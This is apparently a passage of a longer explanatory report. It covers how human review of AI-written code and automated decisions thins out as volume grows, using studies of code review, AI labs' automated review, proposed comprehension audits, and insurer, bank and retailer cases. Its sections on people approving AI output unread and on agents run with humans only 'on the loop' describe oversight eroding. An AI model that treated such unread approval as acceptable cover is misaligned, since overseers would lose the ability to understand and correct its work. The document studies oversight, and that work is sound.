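People who can avoid effort often will. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about a quarter still did, despite more explicit instructions. They had to switch recruitment platforms and use screen recordings to get a group that complied. A software company that lets its users choose, or that designs its product according to their ratings, will therefore tend to remove the features that keep users alert.

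An employer can require those features, but people will use them without paying much attention if the work seems pointless. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people with experience in psychology or computer science to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline cases or on areas where they had learned the AI was weak. The workshops didn't test which approach caught more errors, but they suggest that people object to tedious checking more than to effort.

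Some workers choose manual work even when automation is easier. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

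## What happens to human review when AI writes more than people can read?

AI agents write code faster than anyone can read it, so a company whose programmers use them soon has more changes than its reviewers have time to check carefully, however skilled, alert and willing they are. The company can find more reviewers, let the changes wait, have people read each one less closely, or skip human review for some of them.

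### Why people can review only so much code

At most software companies, programmers propose changes to the shared code by submitting a pull request. A colleague reads it, comments on particular lines and may ask for revisions. Once the reviewer approves, somebody merges the change into the shared code. A team that requires this approval has a human in the loop.

Code review developed as a faster, lighter version of code inspection, in which people with assigned roles went through new code together in a meeting. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) write in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* that companies want reviewers to catch errors and suggest improvements, but also to learn how the code works, pass on what they know and come to share responsibility for it.

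Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 people who review code at a large software company, apparently Microsoft, where three of the four authors work. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week reviewing code.

Suppose that a team's reviewers have H hours between them and that V changes arrive. If people review a share s of the changes and spend a time t on each, then

V × s × t = H

A team that has 40 hours a week to review 100 changes can spend 24 minutes on each. If the number of changes doubles, the team can spend 12 minutes on each, or 24 minutes on half of them and none on the rest.

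The team could also raise H, since programmers who no longer write code by hand have more time to read it. But many of them dislike replacing writing with reading. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used language models to sort 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads about code review. One programmer wrote that reading AI-generated code for a few hours was more draining than writing code for twice as long. Others doubted that extra hours would be enough, because each new reviewer adds a fixed amount of capacity while AI multiplies what every programmer can produce.

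### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of what a company does when AI writes more than its people can read. It covers an unnamed business software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company put no limit on how much AI they could use. It gave the researchers its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

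The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company was labelling about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. AI may not account for all of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and attributed a rise of about 1.5 times to AI.

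The company also had more developers, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that an automated reviewer examined rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

These percentages don't show how much the total had grown. The table converts them into pull requests for every 100 the company handled in early 2025. The conversion treats the rounded shares and the growth in volume as covering the same months, so the results are approximate.

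| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval (a human approved without comment) | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, though the share they commented on nearly halved. Approvals without a comment nearly tripled, and the number of changes that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. Someone could use these figures to claim either that human review had expanded or that it had collapsed.

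He and colleagues found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have kept doing about as much close reading as before and approved the rest without it.

The formula above gives a rough idea of how much less time people spent reviewing each change. If each reviewer spent as many hours as before, H grew by a factor of 1.5 while V grew by a factor of 3.1, so s × t fell by about half. The share of changes that people reviewed fell by about a quarter, so the time spent on each reviewed change would have fallen by more than a third. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the time per line would have fallen by nearly two thirds. He and colleagues didn't measure reviewing time, though, and people may have spent more time reviewing than before, since activity outside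 normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent of the total.

A silent approval, like an approved permission prompt, doesn't show how closely anyone looked, and an automated reviewer may already have raised the points a person would have made. Even when code had "no human review," the developer who submitted it may have checked what the AI wrote.

### How the company kept up

People reviewed a smaller share of all pull requests, whether or not they had an AI label. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those with the label were no less likely to get a human review than the others, so greater trust in AI-written code doesn't seem to explain the drop.

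After accounting for size, AI-written changes also took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to a merge and drew about 9 percent more human comments, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision. This suggests that people found them harder to assess, although developers may also have given AI the more complicated jobs.

Before volume rose, nine in ten of the pull requests that got a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours of the first work on them. That figure reached 114 hours at the peak and was still 73 in 2026. Across all pull requests, however, the wait had peaked at about 66 hours and was falling again, because fewer of them were getting written human comments. Late in the period, the company began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human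 review rather than by reviewing faster.

The company could have let AI write the code and had its engineers spend their time reading it instead. But its target counted merged pull requests, so reading a colleague's code did nothing to raise an engineer's own count. The company also put its money into producing code. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while each developer's output rose 1.7 times. With that much to spend, the company could presumably have paid for more reading.

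This is one unusual company, with a public target, many new projects and no cap on AI spending. He and colleagues regard its productivity gains as an upper bound on what other companies should expect, and the strain on its reviewers may also have been exceptional.

### What a flat revert rate can't show

Reverts, which are pull requests that cancel an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. They should have risen if thinner review had let in much worse code. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging AI-written code than after merging other code, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs.

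This is good evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but weaker evidence that human review made no difference. If changes without human review were twice as likely to need reverting as the others, the rise in their share from 11 to 32 percent would have increased the company's overall revert rate by only about 19 percent. Better AI models or the new automated reviewers could easily have hidden an increase of that size.

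Reverts also count only errors that somebody noticed and chose to undo. A developer with an AI agent may find it quicker to patch a fault than to remove the change that caused it. He and colleagues estimate that, at the company's April 2026 level of AI use, developers were opening 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, and 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They also had no data on outages, security holes, or how hard the code would be to change in a few years.

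Another possible explanation for the flat rate is less worrying: human reviewers had never caught many of the errors that lead to reverts, or the automated reviewers caught as many as people did. In either case, the company would have lost few corrections when people stopped reading. It may still have lost other benefits of code review, such as engineers' knowledge of how the product works.

### What reviewers say about it

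Reviewers in Newman and colleagues' survey reported the same pressure. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 47 percent said they more often fell short of the thorough review they wanted to give, and 19 percent said they did so less often. Forty-two percent felt more pressure to review quickly, and 13 percent felt less. The researchers also interviewed 24 developers, one of whom said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Only about 9 percent of those invited answered the survey, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

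The author of a change used to be its first check, because writing code by hand forces a person to think about each line. When AI writes the code, the author may not have checked it. Forty-nine percent of respondents said it had become more common for an author to be unable to explain a change, and 26 percent said it had become less common. If the author hasn't read the code, the reviewer is the first person to look at it instead of the second. If the reviewer then approves it without reading it, the change has two people's names on it but neither of them has read it.

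Interviewees also said they could no longer decide how carefully to review code based on who wrote it. One used to read less closely when a colleague had a good record, but now felt obliged to treat every pull request as if an intern had written it. This makes the shortage of time worse, because reviewers had relied on their trust in particular people to decide what they could safely skim.

Most respondents thought AI had made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it found it no easier to keep up with the volume than those who didn't, and slightly harder on average. The most likely reason is that people turn to AI when they have too much to review.

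Seventy-one percent said their reviews had shifted towards broader questions, such as how a change is designed and whether it solves the right problem. Some welcomed this, since AI could deal with the small faults. Others had run out of time for the details. A reviewer who looks only at the design will miss errors in individual lines, so the shift is safe only if something else catches them.

### Inside the AI laboratories

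AI companies have gone further than most in letting AI write their code. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. Google adds that its engineers approve the code, but engineers can approve code without reading all of it.

Errors here can do unusual damage because a flaw in the code that trains a model can end up in the model, where it may be hard to detect. Fixing it can require the laboratory to retrain the model. Bodkin and colleagues also point out that laboratories use new models internally before releasing them, and that some serious incidents in 2026 involved unreleased models. Safety rules that apply only at release would come too late for those incidents.

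Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that if its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". A company in a hurry will want to remove a bottleneck, but human review is also the last point at which a person could notice that something was wrong.

Anthropic already relies on automated review. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published an outline of the steps by which an organisation adopts AI. He placed Anthropic on the third step and said it was pushing toward the fourth. At the third step, the safeguards are automatic reviews and controls on what goes into the agents, and people manage only the exceptions. At the fourth, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude starts most of them. At both steps people are at most "on the loop", meaning that they monitor the agents and can intervene but don't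 approve each action.

Two months later Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its research and development work. By its definition, this means Claude does most of the work from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. The definition doesn't require the person to understand what she approves, as Bodkin and colleagues note, so a silent approval would satisfy it.

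Some staff at AI companies say they no longer read much of what models write. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he and his colleagues were losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research that models carry out, and that he barely looked at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said that staff had to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another had produced. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

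These remarks come from only a few people, so they can't show how common the habit is. Bodkin and colleagues quote them to support their own proposal, and Selsam was writing a statement about the risks of AI, so he had a reason to stress the loss of control. The laboratories' published figures don't show how common the habit is either. They cover how much AI does and how often people intervene, but not how much of the code anybody reads or understands.

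### Open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues used the review records of open-source projects as a stand-in because anyone can inspect them. They compared the first three months of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026 across 2,135 collections of code belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. The typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code by the end.

Most changes still got a human review. The share of pull requests reviewed by someone other than the author stayed close to 80 percent for those with no trace of AI. For those with a trace of AI, the share was usually about eight percentage points lower, and it was 71 percent in June 2026. The gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests, so a few busy projects may be responsible for it.

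Human review fell most sharply for 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, which Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and a fifth in June 2026. The accounts produced about 15 percent of all merged changes in June 2026. Their share of the changes that no other person had reviewed was nearly 40 percent that month, up from about 10 percent in early 2024. Bodkin and colleagues identified the accounts by volume alone, and some may be submitting routine updates that need little attention. In projects that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44 percent of such accounts' changes.

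Reviewers also left fewer comments per line of code. In early 2024 they left about 4 comments per thousand lines. By June 2026 that had fallen to 1.8 for changes with no trace of AI and 1.4 for changes that showed traces of it. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign of declining attention.

Longer changes also account for much of the decline in comments per line. For code with no trace of AI, the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the average number of comments fell from about 1.45 to 1.1. Comments per change therefore fell by about a quarter, much less than comments per line. If AI writes wordier code, 600 lines could also contain only as much to object to as 370 lines once did. But longer changes take longer to read, and there is no evidence here that reviewers spent the extra time.

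Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite trend in another set of open-source projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests that agents had written got no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for code written by people. Developers seem to have tried merging agents' work unchecked and then decided against it. This is one of the few signs of people bringing back a check without being told to, but it depends on who counts as a reviewer. In 40 percent of cases, the only person who examined the agent's work was the developer who had assigned the task. Agarwal and colleagues warn that independent review looks more common for agents' code than for people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less common if she counts as an author checking her own work.

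Neither study provides much evidence about what happens inside a laboratory. Bodkin and colleagues could trace AI in only 17 percent of pull requests by the end. That is a minimum, since many tools leave no mark, but it is far below the 75 percent or more that the laboratories report. Open-source projects also discuss changes in public, where outsiders can see who approved what. If anything, these projects probably show an earlier stage of what the laboratories have experienced.

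### Testing whether anyone understands the code

A count of reviews can't show whether the reviewers understood what they approved, so Bodkin and colleagues propose questioning them in a "comprehension audit". Independent auditors working inside a laboratory choose a piece of work, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They study it without telling the people responsible, then call those people to a meeting at short notice so they have little time to prepare.

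The meeting resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis and might last 90 minutes. The team has to explain how the work is designed, what the code does, how it can fail and why they made their choices. They may use AI to find and display things but not to answer questions. At least one person on the team must be able to answer on each important point. The auditors don't ask why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field could explain it.

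If the team fails, the laboratory must pause the release of anything that depends on the work, even internally, until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its authority to release anything. Individuals would face no penalty, which should make them more willing to admit what they don't know.

An audit could reveal a misunderstanding that a review record would not, as in this invented example. A team has built a system that runs experiments and automatically passes on the best resulting model. People reviewed every pull request, and the team leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, he says the system leaves it out of the ranking. But the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs, so an unfinished run could win, and nobody in the room knows whether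 one ever has.

The auditors would examine only a sample. If a fraction f of a laboratory's work would fail and they audit n pieces at random, the chance that they find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the laboratory's work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only one piece in twenty would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. But the auditors couldn't tell from a single failure which rate applied, because 17 audits would find at least one 58 percent of the time even at the lower rate. They would need a larger sample, or several failures, before concluding that understanding had broken down.

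An audit takes little time from the people it examines. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month trial of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory staff's time, or about seven staff hours per audit, not counting the time to set up access. A failed audit that delayed a release would hurt the laboratory more. A laboratory racing its competitors would want to avoid such a delay, and auditors who depend on the laboratory for access or income might hesitate to fail it.

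Nobody has tried a comprehension audit yet. It wouldn't replace review, since it would leave most individual errors uncorrected. It might help more by changing how people work between audits. Someone who could have to explain a change next week has a reason to read it today, much as the pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation checked it more. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, but neither promise covers testing what the staff understand.

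### Does a person need to approve every merge?

Some companies have decided that human review isn't worth keeping. Newman and colleagues quote the instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." OpenAI has also built what some engineers call a software factory, where agents develop a product with little or no human involvement. In contrast, guidelines from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, and Debian, a volunteer project that maintains an operating system, require a human to review every change.

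People who would end human review argue that it has already stopped working, because nobody can read every line when agents produce thousands an hour, and reviewers can only pretend to keep up. They would have people decide what the software should do and test whether it does it. One practitioner in Agarwal and colleagues' collection compared this to tasting a dish instead of reviewing the recipe. This approach works when a fault has an effect that testers can notice, but a security hole may have none until an attacker finds it.

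Their opponents care about who answers for the code and who understands it. One wrote, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it". Engineers also learn a system well enough to repair it by reading changes, and senior engineers teach junior ones the same way. Many of the practitioners expect that without this reading, engineers will suffer the same decline that Mitchell and colleagues fear in people who supervise agents, with each skipped check making the next one harder. Agarwal and colleagues present this as a hypothesis drawn from what people write online, and nobody has measured it.

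The disagreement is partly about what review is for. If its only purpose is to catch errors, an automated reviewer could replace people once it catches as many as they do. But an automated reviewer can't replace them, however accurate it is, if review is meant to ensure that somebody understands the product. Engineers could, however, learn the product in other ways.

When a reviewer glances at a change and approves it without comment, the review catches almost nothing, teaches the reviewer almost nothing, and only adds someone to blame. This is a problem for a rule that a person must approve every merge. If the company that He and colleagues studied had adopted such a rule and changed nothing else, the same reviewers would have had to approve 50% more changes. They were already approving most changes without comment, so they would probably have handled the extra ones the same way.

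Many practitioners therefore favour having a person approve the changes that could do serious harm and leaving the rest to automated checks. Similarly, He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go ahead without human review, to set targets for how much people review as well as for output, and to track the code that nobody reads. A rule based on risk only helps if the company can tell which changes are risky. Some of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described changes that looked like small repairs and passed their tests, but broke something elsewhere. One such fix would have disrupted how nearly everyone viewed their email, and the team noticed only after merging it.

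A company can also give its reviewers less to read. Among remedies that didn't involve AI reviewers, Newman and colleagues' respondents most often rated it helpful to expect authors to review their own changes before asking anyone else to. Twenty-seven percent put this among their top two. Eighteen percent had seen teams block pull requests above a certain size. These are opinions about what helps, not measurements, and an author can skim her own pull request as easily as a colleague can. But she knows what she asked the AI to do, so she should need less time than anyone else to check whether it did.

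## Where have cost savings removed human judgment, and when did it return?

Companies outside software have also tried to spend less on human attention. Some have let machines make decisions that people used to make, while others have kept a person who signs each decision but has too little time to judge it.

### Signing denials in batches

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. The software involved was simple, but few cases have such good figures on how long people spent deciding.

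Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Typically a nurse screens the claim, and then a medical director (a doctor on the insurer's staff) makes the decision. Former Cigna executives said that refusing a claim this way could cost a few hundred dollars. Many tests cost no more than that, so Cigna paid for them without review, and the expense of human review protected those patients too.

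More than a decade before the investigation, Cigna introduced PXDX, a list of the procedures it accepts for each diagnosis. When a claim doesn't fit the list, the system marks it for denial, and a medical director signs the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to company records, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full time for those two months.

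The 1.2 seconds could be misleading if the doctors did some of their thinking beforehand, for example by studying the list. But one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than 10 seconds for each. A former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to submit 50.

The savings depended on this speed. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. If denying a claim after a proper review cost $200, the reviews would have cost more than the denials saved. Cigna acknowledged in a presentation that the denials would "create a negative customer experience", but added the test anyway.

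One patient, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused again because he had no earlier record of the deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid. Few patients take a denial to outside review, and Cigna expected only 5 percent to appeal at all. If one denial in five were wrong, appeals at that rate could correct at most a quarter of the wrong ones.

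Cigna called the investigation "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) also quotes the company as saying that PXDX is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". Cigna added that the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that most patients pay nothing extra when it denies a claim. It has a point about the software, since few people today would call a list of matching codes AI, but a more capable system wouldn't have given the doctors any more time to check it.

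Patients sued Cigna in 2023. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its process complied. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that the plan's wording rules out Cigna's reading, under which an algorithm could decide as long as a doctor "pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

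At that stage of a case, a judge assumes that most of the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Cigna can still contest the facts. It has already shown that PXDX played no part in the denials of three of the six patients, who therefore can't sue over its use. In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the remaining plaintiffs ask on 29 October 2026 to represent other patients, with written arguments continuing until March 2027.

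### Enough time, but not enough freedom

The insurer UnitedHealth faces a similar lawsuit over nH Predict, software that projects how long a patient will need nursing-facility care after leaving hospital. Patients and their heirs allege that the company used it in place of doctors to end coverage. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports their claim that this forced patients to pay up to $70,000 for continuing care.

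UnitedHealth replies that only a doctor can refuse coverage. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve a stay but not refuse it. If a coordinator can't tell whether a stay is necessary, one of about 122 medical directors reviews the patient's information and decides. UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a tool that helps patients and staff plan care.

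Whether 122 doctors are enough depends on how many cases reach them. If each works 1,600 hours a year, they would have nearly two hours per case at 100,000 cases a year, and less than 12 minutes at a million.

Even staff with plenty of time could feel obliged to follow the software. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the health news outlet STAT that managers set a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the projected length. If the goal applied to each patient, staff had almost no room to disagree with the projection, since 1 percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If it applied to an average over many patients, they could have lengthened some stays and shortened others. The lawsuit also alleges that UnitedHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the projections.

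A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The software may not be the reason, because UnitedHealth also began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time. The increase also doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong.

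In the same order, issued in March 2026, the court told UnitedHealth to hand over documents that may settle some of this. They cover how nH Predict works, whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions, how the company evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data.

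The remaining claims concern only whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the court hasn't ruled on that yet. At a hearing on 1 September 2026, the judge let the company amend its answer to the lawsuit and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026).

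### Replacing the reviewer at Meta

For years, Meta's employees assessed new features of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks such as violating users' privacy or harming children. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90 percent of these assessments. The product team fills in a questionnaire, and an AI system assesses the risk from the answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions, people would still handle complex cases, and products in the European Union would go through a separate process.

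Automation could in principle improve the human reviews that remain. If Meta's reviewers kept the same hours and handled a tenth of the assessments, they could spend ten times as long on each. TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec* quotes one person who thought a company needs AI to be both quick and thorough, provided that people still check the system. But Meta would gain little money unless it also cut reviewers' hours or launched products sooner.

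The questionnaire is also a weak point because the team that wants to launch a product supplies the evidence about its risks. A team that hasn't thought of a risk won't report it, and the system may then classify the product as low-risk. An experienced reviewer might have asked about something that wasn't on the form.

The 90 percent figure was an upper limit in a plan, so it doesn't show how many assessments Meta automated or whether more harmful features got through. Such harm would be hard to trace to automation, because if a feature turned out to be bad for teenagers a year after its launch, nobody could be sure that a human reviewer would have stopped it. Meta still has a reason to keep some reviews, because an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission requires them for privacy.

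### Customer service at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, turned much of its customer service over to a chatbot. According to Gizmodo, Klarna claimed that AI handled two thirds of customer conversations in its first month and did the work of 700 agents. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* puts the number of conversations that month at 2.3 million. Seven hundred full-time agents would have had about three minutes for each, so many must have been short, unless agents usually handle several at once. Klarna's total workforce, which includes more than customer service, also fell from 3,800 to 2,000. The company attributed the drop to people leaving, not layoffs.

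In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given cost too much weight and had ended up with "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). He wanted customers always to be able to talk to a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a trial in which workers log in remotely on flexible terms, much as Uber's drivers do. Klarna still outsourced work to a few thousand human agents when it announced the return to human service, and Siemiatkowski hoped that workers on these terms would eventually replace them.

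A spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and that, apart from the freelance agents, it still wasn't replacing employees who left. Siemiatkowski said the change wouldn't necessarily mean large-scale rehiring, according to ITPro. Sacra reports that by early 2026 the chatbot was doing the work of more than 850 agents, about a fifth more than at its launch. Siemiatkowski has described human help as a service for VIPs.

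In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the finance workers' union that it would eliminate 90 jobs, including 45 that it planned to replace with a voice bot on its customer enquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the bank to the workplace relations tribunal, Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports, and in August, weeks after announcing the cuts, the bank reversed them.

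The cuts are hard to justify even by the bank's own figure. Two thousand calls a week is about 44 for each of the 45 employees, or nine a day. Removing them would free 45 full-time employees only if each call took up about 50 minutes of paid time. The bank may have expected the bot to take over more calls later.

The bank confirmed to Information Age that its assessment had been wrong. In HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank says it should have been more thorough, and that it apologised to the employees and let them choose between staying, moving to another job at the bank and leaving. The reversal covered the 45 jobs tied to the bot, half of the planned cuts.

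### Did Amazon bring back senior approval?

Amazon's shopping website and app went down for nearly six hours in March 2026 after an erroneous "software code deployment", and customers couldn't complete purchases or check prices. A senior executive then asked staff to attend a normally optional meeting, according to the Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. In a briefing note for the meeting, Amazon listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a recent run of incidents. It also wrote that safeguards for some new uses of generative AI were "not yet fully established", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that, as a result, junior and mid-level engineers would need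 a senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change.

Amazon gave Fortune (2026) a different account. It said only one of the incidents was related to AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. It described the meeting as a regular weekly review. The note and the denial could both be accurate if the rule applied only to certain teams, or if Amazon dropped it after writing the note. The case is weak evidence that a company restored a human check.

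The rule might not have prevented the outage, either. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon attributed the outage to an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not to faulty code written by AI. A senior colleague who knew the system might have recognised the mistake, but one who only looked for bugs in the code might not have.

The rule would also take up senior engineers' time. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* points out that Amazon wants more oversight from fewer people. If senior engineers must approve more changes in the same hours, many of their approvals could become as quick as the silent ones at the company He and colleagues studied.

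### What brings people back

These reports show no failure at Meta. The other companies faced different kinds of pressure, and some responded more than others.

| Company | Who bore the errors | Source of pressure | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | The company and its shoppers | A six-hour outage | Senior approval, according to the leaked note, but Amazon denies requiring it |
| Commonwealth Bank | Callers and staff | A union and a tribunal case | All 45 jobs tied to the bot |
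| Klarna | Customers | Poor service and concern for the brand | The option of a person, while the chatbot's workload grew |
| Cigna | Patients and their doctors | Press reports and a lawsuit | Nothing by court order so far |
| UnitedHealth | Patients and their families | Press reports, a Senate investigation and a lawsuit | Nothing by court order so far, and the company says doctors always decided |

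Companies seem to bring back human judgment sooner when they lose money from the failure themselves. An outage stops Amazon's sales immediately. By contrast, if one in 20 patients appeals when Cigna refuses a valid $350 claim, Cigna keeps an average of $332.50 per claim, even if every appeal succeeds. Patients with valid claims probably appeal more often than others, but the appeal rate would have to be many times higher before careful review saved Cigna money.

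Customers who can leave also put pressure on a company, though less than one might expect. Shoppers who dislike Klarna's service can pay another way, and Siemiatkowski cited the brand as a reason to keep people available. But Klarna only needed to let dissatisfied customers reach a person, and the chatbot could keep handling the rest. Patients have less choice. The man who appealed over his blood test was insured by Cigna through his employer, and someone recovering in a nursing facility can't easily look for another insurer.

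Commonwealth Bank's employees could see that calls were still coming in, and their union could dispute the bank's figures publicly and bring a case before the jobs disappeared. Cigna's doctors also knew how little time they spent on each claim, but the former doctors who spoke to ProPublica stayed anonymous because they feared breaking confidentiality agreements. It probably also helped that the bank's staff were still in their jobs, so the bank could reverse its decision without recruiting or training anyone.

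Courts can intervene when customers can't leave and employees can't speak, but they are slow. Both insurance lawsuits began in 2023, and neither has reached a trial. Judge Drozd ruled that patients may seek an order changing how Cigna handles claims, so the case could eventually bring back doctors' judgment. The order would have to specify what counts as a review, because if it only required doctors to open the patient's file, Cigna could comply and still spend just a few seconds on each claim.

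### How common are reversals?

These cases can't show how often companies bring people back. Reporters write about outages and embarrassing reversals but rarely about chatbots that work well, so reported cases over-represent failures, and probably also failures that ended in a reversal.

Sign-offs that exist only in name, by contrast, could be much more common than the news suggests, because outsiders are unlikely to learn of them without leaked documents or a lawsuit. Cigna had used PXDX for more than a decade before reporters obtained its records, and insurance executives told the reporters that similar systems had existed throughout the industry.

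Fortune cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return. Many companies therefore had a reason to reconsider, but the survey doesn't show how many brought people back. Some of the disappointing projects may never have replaced anyone, and a company may keep a chatbot that saves less than it had hoped. Klarna, for example, admitted that quality had suffered but kept using AI for most of the work.

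To measure how common reversals are, researchers would have to choose a sample of companies before anyone knew how their projects would turn out, record which human decisions each company automated, and return a year or two later. They would also need to know how long people spent on each decision and how often those people disagreed with the machine. Counting employees wouldn't be enough, since Cigna had medical directors on its payroll the whole time.

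## Can another AI system take over the human check?

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank brought people back when automation disappointed them. Companies that sell AI agents have instead tried having a second AI system do the check.

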